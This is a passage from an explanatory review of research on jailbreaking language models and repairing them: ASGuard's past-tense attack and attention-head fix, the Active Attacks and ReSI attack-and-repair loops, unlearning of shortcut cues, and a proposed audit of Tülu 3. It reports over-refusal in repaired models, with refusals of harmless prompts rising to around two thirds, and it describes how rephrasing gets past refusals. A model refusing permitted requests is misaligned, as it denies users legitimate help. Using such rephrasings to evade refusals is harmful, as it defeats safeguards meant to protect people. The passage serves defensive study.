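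In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for the internal cause in four open models. They compared requests that a model refused only in the present tense with requests it refused in both tenses, and identified attention heads that mattered only for the first group. Disabling these heads lowered the attack's success rate in Llama 3.1 from 42% to 29%, while disabling random heads had little effect. They then learned scaling factors that weakened the heads' influence, applied them while fine-tuning the model to refuse, and removed them afterward.

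This reduced the success rate in Llama to 8%, but refusals of difficult harmless prompts rose from 28.9% to 66.8%. In Qwen2.5 they rose from 12.9% to 70.5%. The success rates of two unrelated attacks on the repaired Llama also fell, from 15% to 1% and from 30% to 15%. The repair may have strengthened refusal in general, or the model may refuse more attacks just because it now refuses two thirds of difficult harmless prompts.

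Park and colleagues also repeated their search for responsible heads after the repair, which few studies do. Most of the original heads no longer appeared, though one remained. Some of the heads that had best distinguished past from present tense did so slightly better than before. The model still detected tense but apparently no longer used it in the same way to decide whether to refuse. An auditor who checked only whether the model could still detect tense would have wrongly concluded that the repair had failed.

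### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

Some methods repeat the cycle automatically. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) periodically fine-tunes the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then resets the attacker to its starting state. Attack styles that used to work no longer earn a reward, so the attacker has to find new ones.

The researchers' comparison shows why a fresh attacker matters. They repaired one set of targets with attacks from the new method and another with attacks from a conventional attacker, whose target had stayed the same throughout. The conventional attacker's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against targets repaired with the new method, while the new method's prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against targets repaired with the conventional attacker. The targets repaired with the conventional attacker thus still had many weaknesses that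 it had not found. All the targets were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to larger and more recent models. In each round, the system uses three attack methods to search for failures, and an automated research agent tries combinations of attack data and training methods. The system accepts an update only if safety improves and the model still follows instructions and answers harmless requests nearly as well as the original model. The process ended after one to three accepted rounds, depending on the model.

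The main test was a multi-message attack that wasn't used in training. Its average success rate against the four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. The share of harmless requests the models answered changed by less than 3 percentage points, a much better result than in the past-tense repairs. One likely reason is that ReSI can add harmless requests that share the attacks' patterns, although the study doesn't isolate their effect. One model lost 5 points on a test of scientific reasoning.

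ReSI never identifies a cue. It keeps whichever training recipe improves the scores, so it doesn't show what the model had been reacting to or why the unfamiliar attack became less effective. That may not matter to a developer who only wants a safer model, which makes ReSI an alternative to diagnosis. A repair aimed at a named cue should do better than retraining on the same number of unexplained attacks. The bookshop owner could test this by training one copy of the assistant each way and testing both against a fresh attacker.

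### How much of the sequence researchers have run

None of these studies covers the whole sequence from a learned attacker's sample to a confirmed cue, a repair and a retest with a fresh attacker, though two come fairly close.

Chen and colleagues found their cues in the training data, confirmed them by rewriting, and repaired the model with machine unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge without teaching the model to refuse. Unlearning reduced the success rate of the attack with three rewrites from 55% to 10.2%, and reduced refusals of harmless requests that began with "Share" from 91.8% to 7.6%. However, the repaired model rarely refuses anything. It refused 5% of the original harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94%. The shortcut disappeared largely because refusal did, which would not satisfy an owner who wants the assistant to decline politely. The researchers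 also tried an optimized string, which succeeded 2.3% of the time, but they had optimized it on the original model, not the repaired one.

Murray and colleagues started from an automated search, as an attack-based audit would, and traced Tülu 3's denial of true statements about inventors back to its cause. They trained models with different numbers of the suspect examples and found that either removing those examples or adding correctly answered questions reduced the false denials. The models still rejected more than 90% of false statements. This is good evidence for both the cause and the repair, but the fault is denying true statements, not failing to refuse, and the search tool is not a trained attacker.

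Tülu 3 would also be a practical target for the complete experiment, since its training data are public. An auditor could train an attacker against it and predict from the attacks alone which patterns the data contain, before looking at the data. To test the diagnosis, the auditor could retrain one copy of the model without the examples that contain those patterns, and a second copy without an equal number of randomly chosen examples. A larger improvement in the first copy would support the diagnosis.
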